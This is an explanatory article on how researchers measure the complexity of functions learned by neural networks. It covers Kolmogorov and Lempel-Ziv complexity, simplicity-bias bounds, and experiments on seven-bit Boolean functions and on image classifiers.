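# Measuring the complexity of functions learned by neural networks

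## What it means to measure the complexity of a learned function

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. The trained network gives an output for every possible input, including unlabelled ones, and this complete input-output rule is the learned function. The rule that generated the labels is the target function. A complexity measure assigns a number to the learned function, or to a proxy for it, which lets researchers ask whether training produced a simple or a complicated rule.

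Interest in such numbers comes from the puzzle that a network large enough to memorize its training data can still generalize, that is, give correct outputs on examples outside that data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the true labels, and without data augmentation or weight penalties, the network fitted every training image and classified 85.75% of new images correctly. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, the same network again fitted every training image, but its accuracy on new images fell to 9.78%, about what guessing would give. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For 50,000 photographs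 of 3,072 numbers each, that is 103,072 weights, a small fraction of the number in the classifier.

One proposed explanation for why neural networks generalize is simplicity bias, the tendency of a network, untrained or trained, to compute functions that score low on some complexity measure. If the rules behind real data also score low, then among all the functions that fit the training labels, the network would tend to learn one close to the target. This explanation makes no testable prediction without a broadly applicable measure of simplicity, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) still describe as elusive in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*.

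### Functions, weights and activations

A network with one hidden layer is enough to show what there is to measure. Each unit in the layer multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ. The network then combines the results with a second set of weights:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_dσ(w_d·x + b_d)

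The value σ(w_j·x + b_j) is the activation of unit j on the input x. Deeper networks feed the activations of one layer into the next. A common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network therefore computes a function made of linear pieces that meet at creases, where some unit switches on or off.

Boolean functions, which take n bits and return one bit, make good test cases because one can write them out in full. For example, the rule "output 1 if at least two of the three input bits are 1" has the truth table 00010111, which lists its outputs on the inputs 000, 001, 010 and so on up to 111. A single ReLU unit can compute this rule by adding the three bits, subtracting 1 and applying ReLU, if any result above 0.5 is read as a 1. Three bits allow 8 inputs and 2^8 = 256 different functions. With seven bits, the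 truth table has 128 entries and there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38.

Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by 10, and its outgoing weight by one tenth, leaves the output the same on every input, because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). But the sum of the squared weights and bias rises from 5 to 400.01, and the activation on the input 111 rises from 2 to 20. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d free scale factors in a layer of d ReLU units, and d! orderings of the units that all give the same function. A layer of 40 units has about 8 × 10^47 such orderings. Reordering preserves the output with any activation function, but rescaling does not with S-shaped ones such as tanh.

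Networks that compute the same function can have very different hidden activations. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied ReLU networks for XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. For each network they tabulated how similar the hidden activations are for every pair of inputs. Networks with spare units could compute exactly the same function and still have nearly uncorrelated tables, while networks that computed different functions could have highly correlated ones. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, had found the same mismatch between function and activations in two-layer linear networks. In one case they chose weights that arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its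 task. Both papers also identify conditions that remove this freedom to vary the activations without changing the function, chiefly that the weights be as small as the task allows. A score based on activations may therefore measure something about the function if training favours small weights, but without such a condition it may describe only one of many ways to compute the function.

### Kolmogorov complexity

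A truth table is a string, and for strings there is a general definition of complexity that dates from the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s is the length of the shortest program that prints s and then halts:

K_U(s) = min{ |p| : U(p) = s }

where U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and |p| is the length of the program p in bits. A string that repeats 01 sixty-four times has a short program. Most strings of that length have none. Fewer than 2^118 programs are shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one in 1,024 of the 128-bit strings can have a complexity below 118. Looks can deceive, as Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013), in *LT^2C^2*, illustrate with the first forty binary digits of π: they look random, but a general rule of fixed length produces as many of them as one likes.

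No program can compute K for every string. Running all programs from the shortest upwards and stopping at the first that prints s does not work, because some programs run forever and no general test identifies them. No other method can work either. Suppose some program did compute K. Then a second program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least N. This second program would contain the program for K, a little extra code, and the digits of N. For large enough N, its total length is far below N bits, yet it prints a string that, by definition, no program shorter than N bits can print. It is still possible to bound K from above. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes a search that runs all programs in parallel and keeps the shortest one found so far that prints s. Ordinary file compressors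 give cruder upper bounds.

The definition also depends on U, which is in effect the programming language. A program in one language can run in another with an interpreter in front of it, so the two complexities of a string differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but a truth table on seven bits has only 128 entries. *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* (2013) puts the length of a typical universal machine in the hundreds to thousands, and warns that the choice of machine matters most for strings shorter than that. Romano and colleagues point out that for any given string there is a machine on which that string has minimal complexity, and according to *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014), there is no neutral machine to use instead. When an experimenter ranks 128-bit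 truth tables by "approximate Kolmogorov complexity", the ranking therefore depends a good deal on the method of approximation.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use this dependence to object to simplicity bias as an explanation of generalization. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single function to generalization, as classical learning theory does for capacity, which is roughly the ability of a whole class of functions to fit arbitrary labels. A change of encoding can also make a simple function complex. The closest results they consider are error bounds based on how well a trained network compresses, but they argue that these bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data are compressible under a prior chosen beforehand, which is an assumption about the data. The objection doesn't affect the complexity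 measurements themselves, but it means that simplicity bias needs evidence both that networks favour functions with low scores and that such functions generalize well on the data in question.

### The choices behind a measure

Defining a complexity measure means choosing what to measure, on which inputs, at what resolution and in what units. One can measure the network's outputs, weights, activations or training process. Rescaling and reordering do not affect measures on outputs, because they do not change the function. Measures on weights are often easier to compute, but they can change while the function stays fixed, as the sum of squares did above.

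With seven-bit inputs, one can test a network on all 128. There are too many possible photographs to test them all, so researchers use training images, test images or points on the lines between them. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a random sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and treated the network's labels on those images as the function. If the measure works on strings, the order of the inputs also matters. For three-bit inputs, "copy the first bit" has the truth table 00001111 if the first bit changes slowest down the list, and 01010101 if it changes fastest. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the effect negligible for simple orders such as counting upwards in binary.

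Resolution can change a score just as easily. The network above computes ReLU(s − 1), where s is the number of ones among the three input bits. We can compare it with a network that has a second unit and computes ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2).

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
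| Bit after the 0.5 threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Once their outputs are thresholded, the two networks have the same truth table, so every measure on truth tables gives them the same score. Before thresholding, one function has two linear pieces on the solid cube whose corners are the eight inputs, and the other has three. A complexity score can also depend on the distance at which inputs are compared. For example, the critical sample ratio is the share of inputs for which some other input within a set radius has a different output. For the majority rule, it is 6/8 at a radius of one bit flip, because only 000 and 111 keep the same output whichever bit is flipped, and 8/8 at a radius of two.

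Some complexity measures give a number of bits, others a number of regions or a ratio. These have no common scale, so we can only compare the measures by checking whether they rank the same functions in the same order.

The polynomial measure of Zhang, Li and colleagues involves all these decisions. They follow the network's outputs along straight lines between pairs of data points, fit a polynomial to a limited number of samples on each line, and average the degrees of its terms, weighted by the absolute size of their coefficients. A fit with coefficient 3 on the degree-1 term and coefficient 1 on the degree-5 term has a normalized effective degree of (3·1 + 1·5)/(3 + 1) = 2. Across 27 training configurations of ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, effective degree rose and the overall size of the weights fell as the gap between training and test accuracy grew. A researcher who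 took small weights as the sign of simplicity would therefore have concluded that the networks with larger gaps were simpler.

The main families of measures differ in these same respects:

- Compression measures, of which Lempel-Ziv complexity is the best known, score a truth table by the number of new patterns it contains.
- Average sensitivity and Fourier degree score a Boolean function by how often single bit flips change its output and by how many bits it combines at once.
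- Region counts give the number of linear pieces in the function of a ReLU network, over a chosen part of the input space.
- The input Jacobian norm is the size of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, usually averaged over images.
- Effective rank and intrinsic dimension estimate how many independent directions the weights, the activations or the training process use.
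- Description length is the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels with the help of a model, including the cost of the model, a trade-off that Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use to predict when more data will move a network from a simple cue to a complex one.

### Expressible, random and trained functions

Even after we choose a measure, the question "how complex are the functions of this network?" can mean three different things. One is how complex a function the architecture (the arrangement of layers and units) can express with the best choice of weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output can express almost all of the 2^128 Boolean functions on seven bits. This doesn't show which of those functions are typical for the network.

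A network's prior over functions is the probability, before training, that random weights compute a given function. It can be estimated by drawing the weights at random many times and counting how often each truth table appears. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly produce no function twice. In the experiment, some functions came up repeatedly, and their estimated probabilities spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample size could resolve. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses "simplicity bias" to mean a preference for simple functions even before training, whereas Zhang, Li and colleagues mean a tendency of the learning process. Not all networks prefer simple functions before training, and *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites some whose specially designed activation functions favour complex ones.

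The complexity of a trained network also depends on the data. A network that fits random labels must learn a complicated function, whatever its bias, so its complexity is best compared with that of other functions that fit the same labels. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, made this comparison for functions of seven bits. They trained on 64 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, functions that fit perfectly. A learner that picks among these at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. They then varied the spread of the initial random weights in networks with tanh units, keeping the architecture, and therefore the set of expressible functions, the same. With a small spread, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target. With a spread eight times as large, the networks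 typically converged on functions more complex than the target, and they generalized much worse on simple targets.

Some evidence supports inferring a trained network's behaviour from that of a network with random weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared how often two training algorithms found particular functions with an estimate of how often random weights would produce them, given that the weights fit the training data. The two agreed closely, with some scatter. But the agreement became significantly worse when they assumed a smaller spread for the random weights, and the weights they measured after training had a variance about ten times smaller than the values they had used in their experiments on image data.

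## Lempel-Ziv complexity of networks on seven-bit inputs

The best-known compression experiments on neural networks measure the Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity of the 128-bit truth tables of seven-bit functions. LZ complexity is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and its rule for counting the patterns in a string comes from an algorithm that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976.

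### Counting the words in a truth table

The algorithm cuts a string into words. A word begins where the last one ended and takes in one bit after another, as long as the same sequence also occurs from some earlier starting position. The earlier copy may overlap the word itself. The first bit that makes the sequence new completes the word, and if the string runs out before that, the unfinished piece still counts. The majority rule on three bits, with the truth table 00010111, gives four words:

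| Word | Starts at bit | Why it ends there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Nothing comes before it, so it is new |
| 001 | 2 | 0 and 00 also occur from bit 1, but 001 does not occur earlier |
| 011 | 5 | 0 and 01 also occur from bit 3, but 011 does not occur earlier |
| 1 | 8 | 1 has occurred before, but the string ends |

Reading a truth table backwards can change the count. The rule "output 1 only if all three bits are 1" has the truth table 00000001, which splits into two words, 0 and 0000001. The reversed table, 10000000, splits into three: 1, 0 and 000000.

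The 1976 rule can copy from any point in the part already read, but a 1978 version can only extend a whole earlier word by one symbol. *The Lempel-Ziv or Ziv-lempel, or, even LZ compression* (2019) gives an example of a repetition that the 1978 version misses as a result.

To turn the word count N into a complexity score for a string x of n bits, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, used this formula:

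K(x) = log₂(n) · [N(x₁…xₙ) + N(xₙ…x₁)] / 2

K(x) = log₂(n) if x consists only of zeros or only of ones

Averaging the two directions gives the measure more possible values. The factor log₂(n) is roughly the number of bits needed to point to a position in the string, which a compressor has to store for each copied word. A constant string of two or more bits has two words, so the general formula would give it 2·log₂(n). But a program that prints it needs only the value of n, which takes about log₂(n) bits, so the special case gives it log₂(n) instead. The majority rule therefore scores 3 × 4 = 12, the rule that needs all three ones scores 3 × 2.5 = 7.5, and a constant rule scores 3.

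With 128 bits, log₂(n) is 7 and all scores are multiples of 3.5. A constant function scores 7. The next lowest score is 17.5, for example for the function that outputs 1 only when all seven input bits are 1. A function that copies the first or last input bit scores 21, and one that copies any of the other five scores 28, a small effect of the order in which the truth table lists the inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of their 2025 article, found scores of up to 179 among 100 million random strings. Since 128 bits are enough to write out any of these strings, the score is not literally the length of a program, but it is useful for comparing strings.

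### One hundred million random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues applied this score to their network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, which has 2,001 weights and biases in total, and estimated its prior over functions from 100 million random draws. With θ for the full set of weights and p(θ) for the distribution they come from, the prior probability of a function f is

P(f) = ∫ 1[the network with weights θ computes f] p(θ) dθ

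where the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

In a plot of P(f) against LZ complexity, every function with a high probability had a low complexity. The plot leaves out functions that appeared only once. Their estimated probability is 10⁻⁸, the lowest that 100 million draws can give, so their true probability may be far lower.

The researchers found a second regularity when they ranked the functions from most to least frequent. The function at rank r had a probability close to 1/(r · ln 2¹²⁸), or about 1/(89r), which is 1.1% for the most common function and 0.11% for the tenth. This curve, a form of Zipf's law, has no adjustable constants, and it fitted about equally well when the researchers changed the distribution of the weights. If it holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The largest sample, of ten billion draws,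 could check only about the top eight of those orders of magnitude, so the rest of the curve is extrapolated.

Complex functions became more common as the number of hidden layers increased from zero to two, probably because the network could express more of them. Beyond two layers, the distribution shifted back towards simple functions.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained the networks on part of the truth table and tested them on the rest. Ordinary gradient descent often failed to fit the training examples, so they used advSGD, a variant that trains more often on examples the network has recently misclassified. Error on new inputs rose with the LZ complexity of the target function. On truly random targets, the networks did no better than chance, and sometimes worse.

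This result may have a trivial explanation. A truth table with very few ones has low LZ complexity, and a network that answers 0 almost everywhere will make few mistakes on it. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with a slightly smaller network, using only targets with equal numbers of ones and zeros. The error still varied a good deal between targets and still rose with LZ complexity.

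### The simplicity-bias bound

The theoretical argument for expecting such a pattern starts with random programs. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022) gives the example of a monkey at a keyboard with M keys. The chance of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits is 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰. But if a computer runs whatever the monkey types, a 21-character program can print "01" 500 times, and the chance of typing that program is 1/M²¹. Leonid Levin made this precise in 1974 with what is now called the coding theorem. When a universal computer runs random programs, it outputs x with probability 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor, where K is the true Kolmogorov complexity.

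A neural network is not a universal computer, so Dingle and colleagues derived a weaker statement that covers ordinary maps from inputs to outputs. If we know the map and the size of its input space, we can run through all the inputs and count how often each output occurs. A standard code gives an output x with probability P(x) a code word of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits, so that frequent outputs get short words. An output with probability 1/1,024 gets 11 bits. Anyone who has the map can recover x from its code word, so the complexity of x, meaning the length of its shortest description, cannot be much greater than the length of the code word. An output whose shortest description takes 40 bits therefore cannot have a probability much above 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

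This description of x takes the map for granted. If the map itself is simple, including it in the description adds little, and the probability of x depends mainly on the complexity of x. The last step replaces the true Kolmogorov complexity with an approximation such as the LZ score, and adds two constants, a and b, to absorb the differences:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−(a·K(x) + b))

Dingle and colleagues present this final form as an assumption to test, not as a theorem. They expect it to hold under five conditions:

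- The map is simple, so that describing it takes far fewer bits than describing a typical output.
- There are many more inputs than outputs, because otherwise the probabilities could not vary much.
- The number of outputs is large.
- The map is nonlinear, since linear maps cannot favour any output.
- The map does not mostly produce strings that only look random, such as the digits of π, because a compressor gives them high scores.

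The estimate of a is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs, divided by the highest complexity score, and b is taken as zero unless a small sample suggests otherwise. For seven-bit functions, this gives a ≈ 128/179 ≈ 0.7. The upper limit on the probability then falls a thousandfold for every 14 points of LZ complexity.

To apply the bound to a network, Valle Pérez and colleagues treat the weights as the input of the map and the learned function as its output. The map is then the architecture, a procedure that reads a list of numbers, uses them as the weights and evaluates the network on every possible input. The length of this procedure's description grows only logarithmically with the number of input bits, while the truth table doubles in length with each extra bit, so the first condition holds when there are enough input bits. They consider the last condition the least understood.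 Their evidence for it is that they saw no function with both high probability and high LZ complexity, which is also what the bound predicts.

Satisfying the bound does not show that a network is biased. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸. With the estimate of a above, the upper limit falls to that value only for the most complex functions, so a network with no bias would satisfy the bound for every function. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the theory predicts what a bias will look like if there is one, but random draws are needed to establish that it exists.

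Dingle and colleagues tested the bound on several systems outside machine learning, including RNA folding, a model of the daily biological clock and a model of financial trading. In each, the probability of an output fell steeply as its LZ complexity rose, and the predicted slope worked well. They also built a map that breaks the first condition. It multiplies a string of 32 bits by a fixed matrix of random plus and minus ones and outputs 1 wherever the result is not negative. This map was strongly biased, with more than half of the inputs producing fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but the favoured outputs were no simpler than the others. When they generated the whole matrix from a single row, a bias towards simple outputs appeared only if that row was very simple.

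### Simple functions that almost never appear

The coding theorem also gives a lower bound on probability. A universal computer can run any program, including the shortest one for x, and random typing produces that program with probability 2^(−K(x)). Every simple string is therefore likely on such a machine. This isn't guaranteed for a network, because a function with a short description in some programming language may still require a very unusual combination of weights. The bound for ordinary maps is therefore only an upper bound, and a simple function can be rare.

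In their 2023 preprint, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on functions of five-bit inputs, whose truth tables have 32 bits. One target was 1001 repeated eight times, which outputs 1 when the last two input bits are equal. Another was 0011 repeated eight times, which copies the second-to-last bit. By the formula above, both have four words in each direction and a score of 20. After training on 16 of the 32 inputs, the networks learned to copy the bit but generalized less well on the two-bit comparison, which had never appeared in 100 million random draws. On the parity of all five bits, they did worse than a random guesser. The LZ score does not predict these results because it measures repetition in the truth table, not how hard the function is for a network to express.

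*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) limits how much outputs far below the bound can weaken the case for simplicity bias. The further an output falls below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it must be. Most inputs are complex, so these outputs can only have a small total probability, however many of them there are. The argument applies to discrete inputs, so using it for a network requires rounding the weights to a finite number of digits. Even then, it does not help someone who needs a network to learn one of these rare functions.

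### Weakening the bias

In the experiments with random ReLU networks, the bias hardly changed with the distribution of the weights, so it was hard to rule out that the networks generalized because of some other property. Mingard and colleagues partly addressed this problem with tanh networks, whose bias does change. These networks had ten hidden layers of 40 units, and their random weights came from normal distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 8. With large weights, a deep tanh network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between two inputs grow from layer to layer. The 2023 preprint shows that in the extreme case of infinite width, depth and standard deviation, the outputs for different inputs become independent coin flips, and all functions are equally likely.

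For each target function, the researchers trained 1,000 networks from different starting weights on half of the truth table until the networks made no training errors. At a spread of 1, where the prior is close to that of a ReLU network, the error on the other half was low for simple targets and rose steadily with target complexity. The advantage over networks at a spread of 8 shrank as the targets became more complex, and both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

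The networks at a spread of 8 were still strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. The average function has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest had a probability of around 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, too low for it to appear in 100 million draws.

To explain why such a large bias is not enough, the researchers looked at P(K), the total probability of all functions with complexity K. The number of functions grows roughly as 2^K, so functions that are 10 bits more complex are about 1,000 times as numerous. If each of them is also 1,000 times less likely, P(K) is the same at every complexity. But if the probability of a function falls only as 2^(−0.8K), then between complexities of 50 and 100 the number of functions grows by a factor of 2⁵⁰ while the probability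 of each falls by a factor of 2⁴⁰. The functions of complexity 100 are then, in total, about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 50.

The measurements roughly match this. At a spread of 1, P(K) was nearly flat, so random weights gave simple, intermediate and complex functions with similar frequency. At a spread of 8, nearly all the probability was on complex functions, and training did not overcome this bias. Good generalization on simple targets therefore requires a preference for simple functions that is about as steep as the growth in the number of functions with complexity, and a moderate preference is not enough. The LZ score only approximates this growth because it stretches the upper end of the scale, so "flat" describes only the overall shape of the distribution.

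### Learning with a cap on complexity

Mingard and colleagues also tested the explanation by forbidding complex functions. Their K-learner discards every function with an LZ complexity above a chosen cap. They trained on 100 of the 128 possible inputs. The other 28 can take any outputs, so 2²⁸ functions, or about 270 million, fit the training data, few enough to check one by one. They applied the cap to the trained networks at both spreads and to a random learner, which is equally likely to pick any function that fits.

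When the cap was below the target's complexity, the learners typically could not fit the training data. The error on new inputs was lowest when the cap equaled the target's complexity. As the cap rose further, the random learner's error grew linearly, but the error of the networks with a spread of 1 hardly changed, because they rarely learned the complex functions that the higher cap allowed. In 10,000 samples, these networks found no solution with a complexity above about 70, while the networks with a spread of 8 found none below about 70.

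Classical learning theory predicts the straight line. If a learner chooses from a set of H functions and fits m examples perfectly, then with probability 1 − δ its error is at most

(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 2⁴⁰ functions, 100 examples and δ = 0.01, this is (27.7 + 4.6)/100, or about 32%. Each further 10 bits of complexity multiplies the number of functions by 1,024 and adds 7 percentage points.

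This formula depends only on the number of functions in the set, so an equally small set of very complicated functions would have the same guarantee, as the 2023 preprint points out. The cap helps because it shrinks the set without excluding the target, which is possible only if the target is simple. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a bias towards low LZ complexity improves generalization when the data come from a function of low LZ complexity.

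### Predicting trained networks from random ones

If the prior matters this much, it should be possible to predict what trained networks will do without training any. Mingard and colleagues tried this with Bayes' rule. If we require a perfect fit to the training set, the rule gives zero probability to functions that make a training error and scales up the prior probabilities of the others by the same factor so that they add to 1.

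Averaged over many training sets, a function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. For a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs, the chance of fitting 64 examples is about 0.9⁶⁴, or 0.1%. There are too many functions to do this calculation for each one, so the researchers grouped them by complexity:

P(K | data) ∝ P(K) · average of (1 − ε)^m over the five most accurate functions of complexity K

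The first factor comes from random weights and does not depend on the data. The second depends on the target and the amount of data but not on the network. It peaks near the complexity of the target, more sharply as m grows. Using only five functions per complexity level is a rough approximation. The stated justification is that the functions with the smallest errors dominate the sum.

They then compared the prediction with the functions found in 1,000 training runs, for three targets of different complexity and several training set sizes. The predicted distributions over complexity matched the main features of the measured ones at both spreads, and using one or fifty functions instead of five made little difference. In a related setup with very wide networks and a squared-error loss, the Bayesian calculation can be done almost exactly, and its results were also close to those of ordinary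 training.

On this task, the choice of training algorithm seems to matter much less than the prior and the data. The test is fairly coarse, though, because it compares only the complexity of the learned functions, and two networks can learn equally complex functions that make quite different mistakes. The researchers also limit their claim to explaining why large networks generalize at all. They accept that the training algorithm may account for further improvements, including those from learning useful features of the data.

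### From truth tables to images

For images, there is no complete truth table to compress, so Mingard and colleagues instead used the critical sample ratio for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. They used this ratio as a rough estimate of how densely the boundaries between classes run through the region around the data.

The researchers trained networks with hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images until the networks fitted every label. The error on new images grew with the spread of the initial weights and with the number of layers, both of which push a tanh network further into the chaotic regime. Random ten-layer networks also had higher critical sample ratios on 1,000 MNIST images at a spread of 2 than at 1. To make the targets more complex, the researchers replaced 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels with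 random ones. As with the Boolean functions, the networks with the stronger simplicity bias did much better on the clean labels, and their advantage shrank as the labels became noisier.

Unlike the Boolean experiments, the image experiments have no Bayesian prediction to compare with the trained networks, because no one can list the functions on 1,000 images by complexity and error. The argument that the same mechanism is at work in both relies on their plots looking similar, even though the plots use different complexity measures.

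## Whether the Lempel-Ziv results depend on the choice of compressor

The seven-bit experiments all use a single measure of complexity, the LZ complexity of a function's truth table. If the same networks looked unbiased under another reasonable measure, the bias would be a property of the compressor rather than the networks.

### The order of the inputs

A function's inputs have no built-in order, but its LZ score depends on the order in which its truth table lists them. For example, if we read four-bit inputs as the numbers 0 to 15, the rule that copies the last bit outputs 1 for odd numbers. In counting order, its table is 0101010101010101, which has three words in either direction and an LZ score of 4 × 3 = 12. If we list the inputs in the order 6, 11, 3, 0, 13, 8, 10, 15, 4, 1, 2, 7, 9, 14, 5, 12, the table becomes 0110100101011010. This table has six words read forwards (0, 1, 10, 100,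 10101 and 1010) and five read backwards, so the same rule scores 4 × 5.5 = 22.

In their 2023 preprint, Mingard and colleagues accept that a complicated order would change the scores a great deal, but reply that such an order takes many bits to specify, so the scores would no longer reflect the complexity of the data. A simple calculation supports this reply. Specifying one of the possible orders of 128 inputs takes log₂(128!) ≈ 716 bits, more than five times the length of the truth table, while "count upwards" takes very few.

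Even when the inputs are listed in a simple order, the LZ score has some error. If the random weights are independent and come from the same distribution, a network is equally likely to copy any of its seven input bits. Yet the LZ scores of these seven functions differ by up to 7 points. At the estimated slope of 0.7, that difference changes the upper limit on the probability by a factor of about 32. A factor of this size is hard to see in a plot spanning many orders of magnitude, but it makes the score a poor guide to which of two similar functions is simpler.

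### Patterns that LZ complexity misses

LZ complexity detects only repeated sequences, so it overestimates the complexity of strings such as the digits of π. Valle Pérez and colleagues don't expect networks to produce many functions that correspond to such strings, because they doubt that a network would predict the output of a good pseudorandom number generator.

They did find signs that the LZ score fails in a more ordinary way. Most of their training targets were functions computed by networks with random weights. Networks did well on these targets even when the LZ score was at its maximum, but did no better than guessing on truly random tables. So a table can have the maximum score without being random, and the researchers suggest that the networks' bias reflects a stronger notion of complexity than LZ. A more modest explanation is that targets computed by a network are, by construction,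 functions that such a network can easily express.

The LZ score also fails when a function is simple by LZ but random networks rarely produce it. For example, the table 1001 repeated eight times is simple by LZ but never appeared in 100 million random networks. Networks trained on 100 of the 128 inputs still generalized well on the seven-bit version of this function and on seven-bit parity. Mingard and colleagues think the large training set may be part of the reason.

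LZ complexity distorts the top of the scale. With an ideal compressor, half of all functions would have the maximum complexity, a quarter would be one bit below it, and so on. The LZ complexities of random strings instead have a broad, hump-shaped distribution. Mingard and colleagues consider this harmless because their conclusions mostly concern simpler functions.

Short strings also make the scale coarse. Scores rise in steps of 3.5, so about 3 × 10³⁸ functions share at most 48 different values between 7 and 179. The problem is worse for four-bit and five-bit inputs, whose tables have only 16 and 32 entries, but the tanh networks with small and large initial weights still differed in the same way as on seven-bit inputs.

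### Four other measures on the same functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues also scored the functions from their 100 million random networks with four other measures:

- The entropy of a truth table depends only on the share p of ones: H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p). It is 0 for a constant table and 1 for a balanced one, with equal numbers of ones and zeros.
- Boolean expression complexity is the number of operations in a formula for the function. The Quine-McCluskey algorithm first simplifies the formula to a few AND terms joined by OR.
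- Generalization complexity, which L. Franco and colleagues designed to capture how hard a function is to learn, adds two shares: the share of one-bit flips that change the output, which is average sensitivity divided by the number of inputs, and the share of two-bit flips that do.
- The critical sample ratio here uses a radius of one bit flip.

Three functions of seven bits show how much these measures can differ. The operation counts below include two-input ANDs and ORs but not negations.

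| Function | LZ | Entropy | Operations | Generalization complexity | Critical sample ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only if all bits are 1 | 17.5 | 0.07 | 6 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Copy the last bit | 21 | 1 | 0 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Parity of all bits | 91 | 1 | 447 | 1 | 1 |

Copying a bit needs no operations, but its critical sample ratio is at its maximum because every input has one flip that changes the output. Parity needs 447 operations because a formula made of ANDs joined by OR has to list all 64 inputs with an odd number of ones. With exclusive-or, the formula would need only six. The generalization complexity of parity is 1 because flipping one bit always changes the output and flipping two never does. A random table also scores about 1, with half coming from one-bit flips and half from two-bit flips.

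All five measures correlated with one another on the functions that random networks computed, and the most frequent functions scored low on each. Low entropy implied low LZ complexity, but the reverse did not hold, since a table such as 0101… has the highest possible entropy and a very low LZ score. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that some measures detected regularity better than others, and they leave open which one best captures the regularity of real-world data.

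These correlations are good evidence that the bias in these networks isn't an artefact of LZ compression. They are weaker evidence that the measures agree in general, because the sample contains only functions that random networks produce, and functions such as parity are rare among them.

### How much of the bias is a preference for unbalanced tables

Entropy is the crudest of these measures, and it could account for much of the bias. In *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) studied the perceptron, a network with a single unit that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its n inputs is positive. They proved that if the unit has no constant term and each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the sizes of the weights, then the number of ones in the truth table takes each value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1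 with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies their signs. With two inputs and weights of size 3 and 2, the four combinations of signs give:

| Weights | Sum for 01 | Sum for 10 | Sum for 11 | Number of ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 3, −2 | −2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| −3, 2 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| −3, −2 | −2 | −3 | −5 | 0 |

The input 00 always gives a sum of zero and an output of 0. Each combination of signs produces a different number of ones, and since the four combinations are equally likely, so are the four numbers. The proof shows that this works for any number of inputs and almost any set of sizes.

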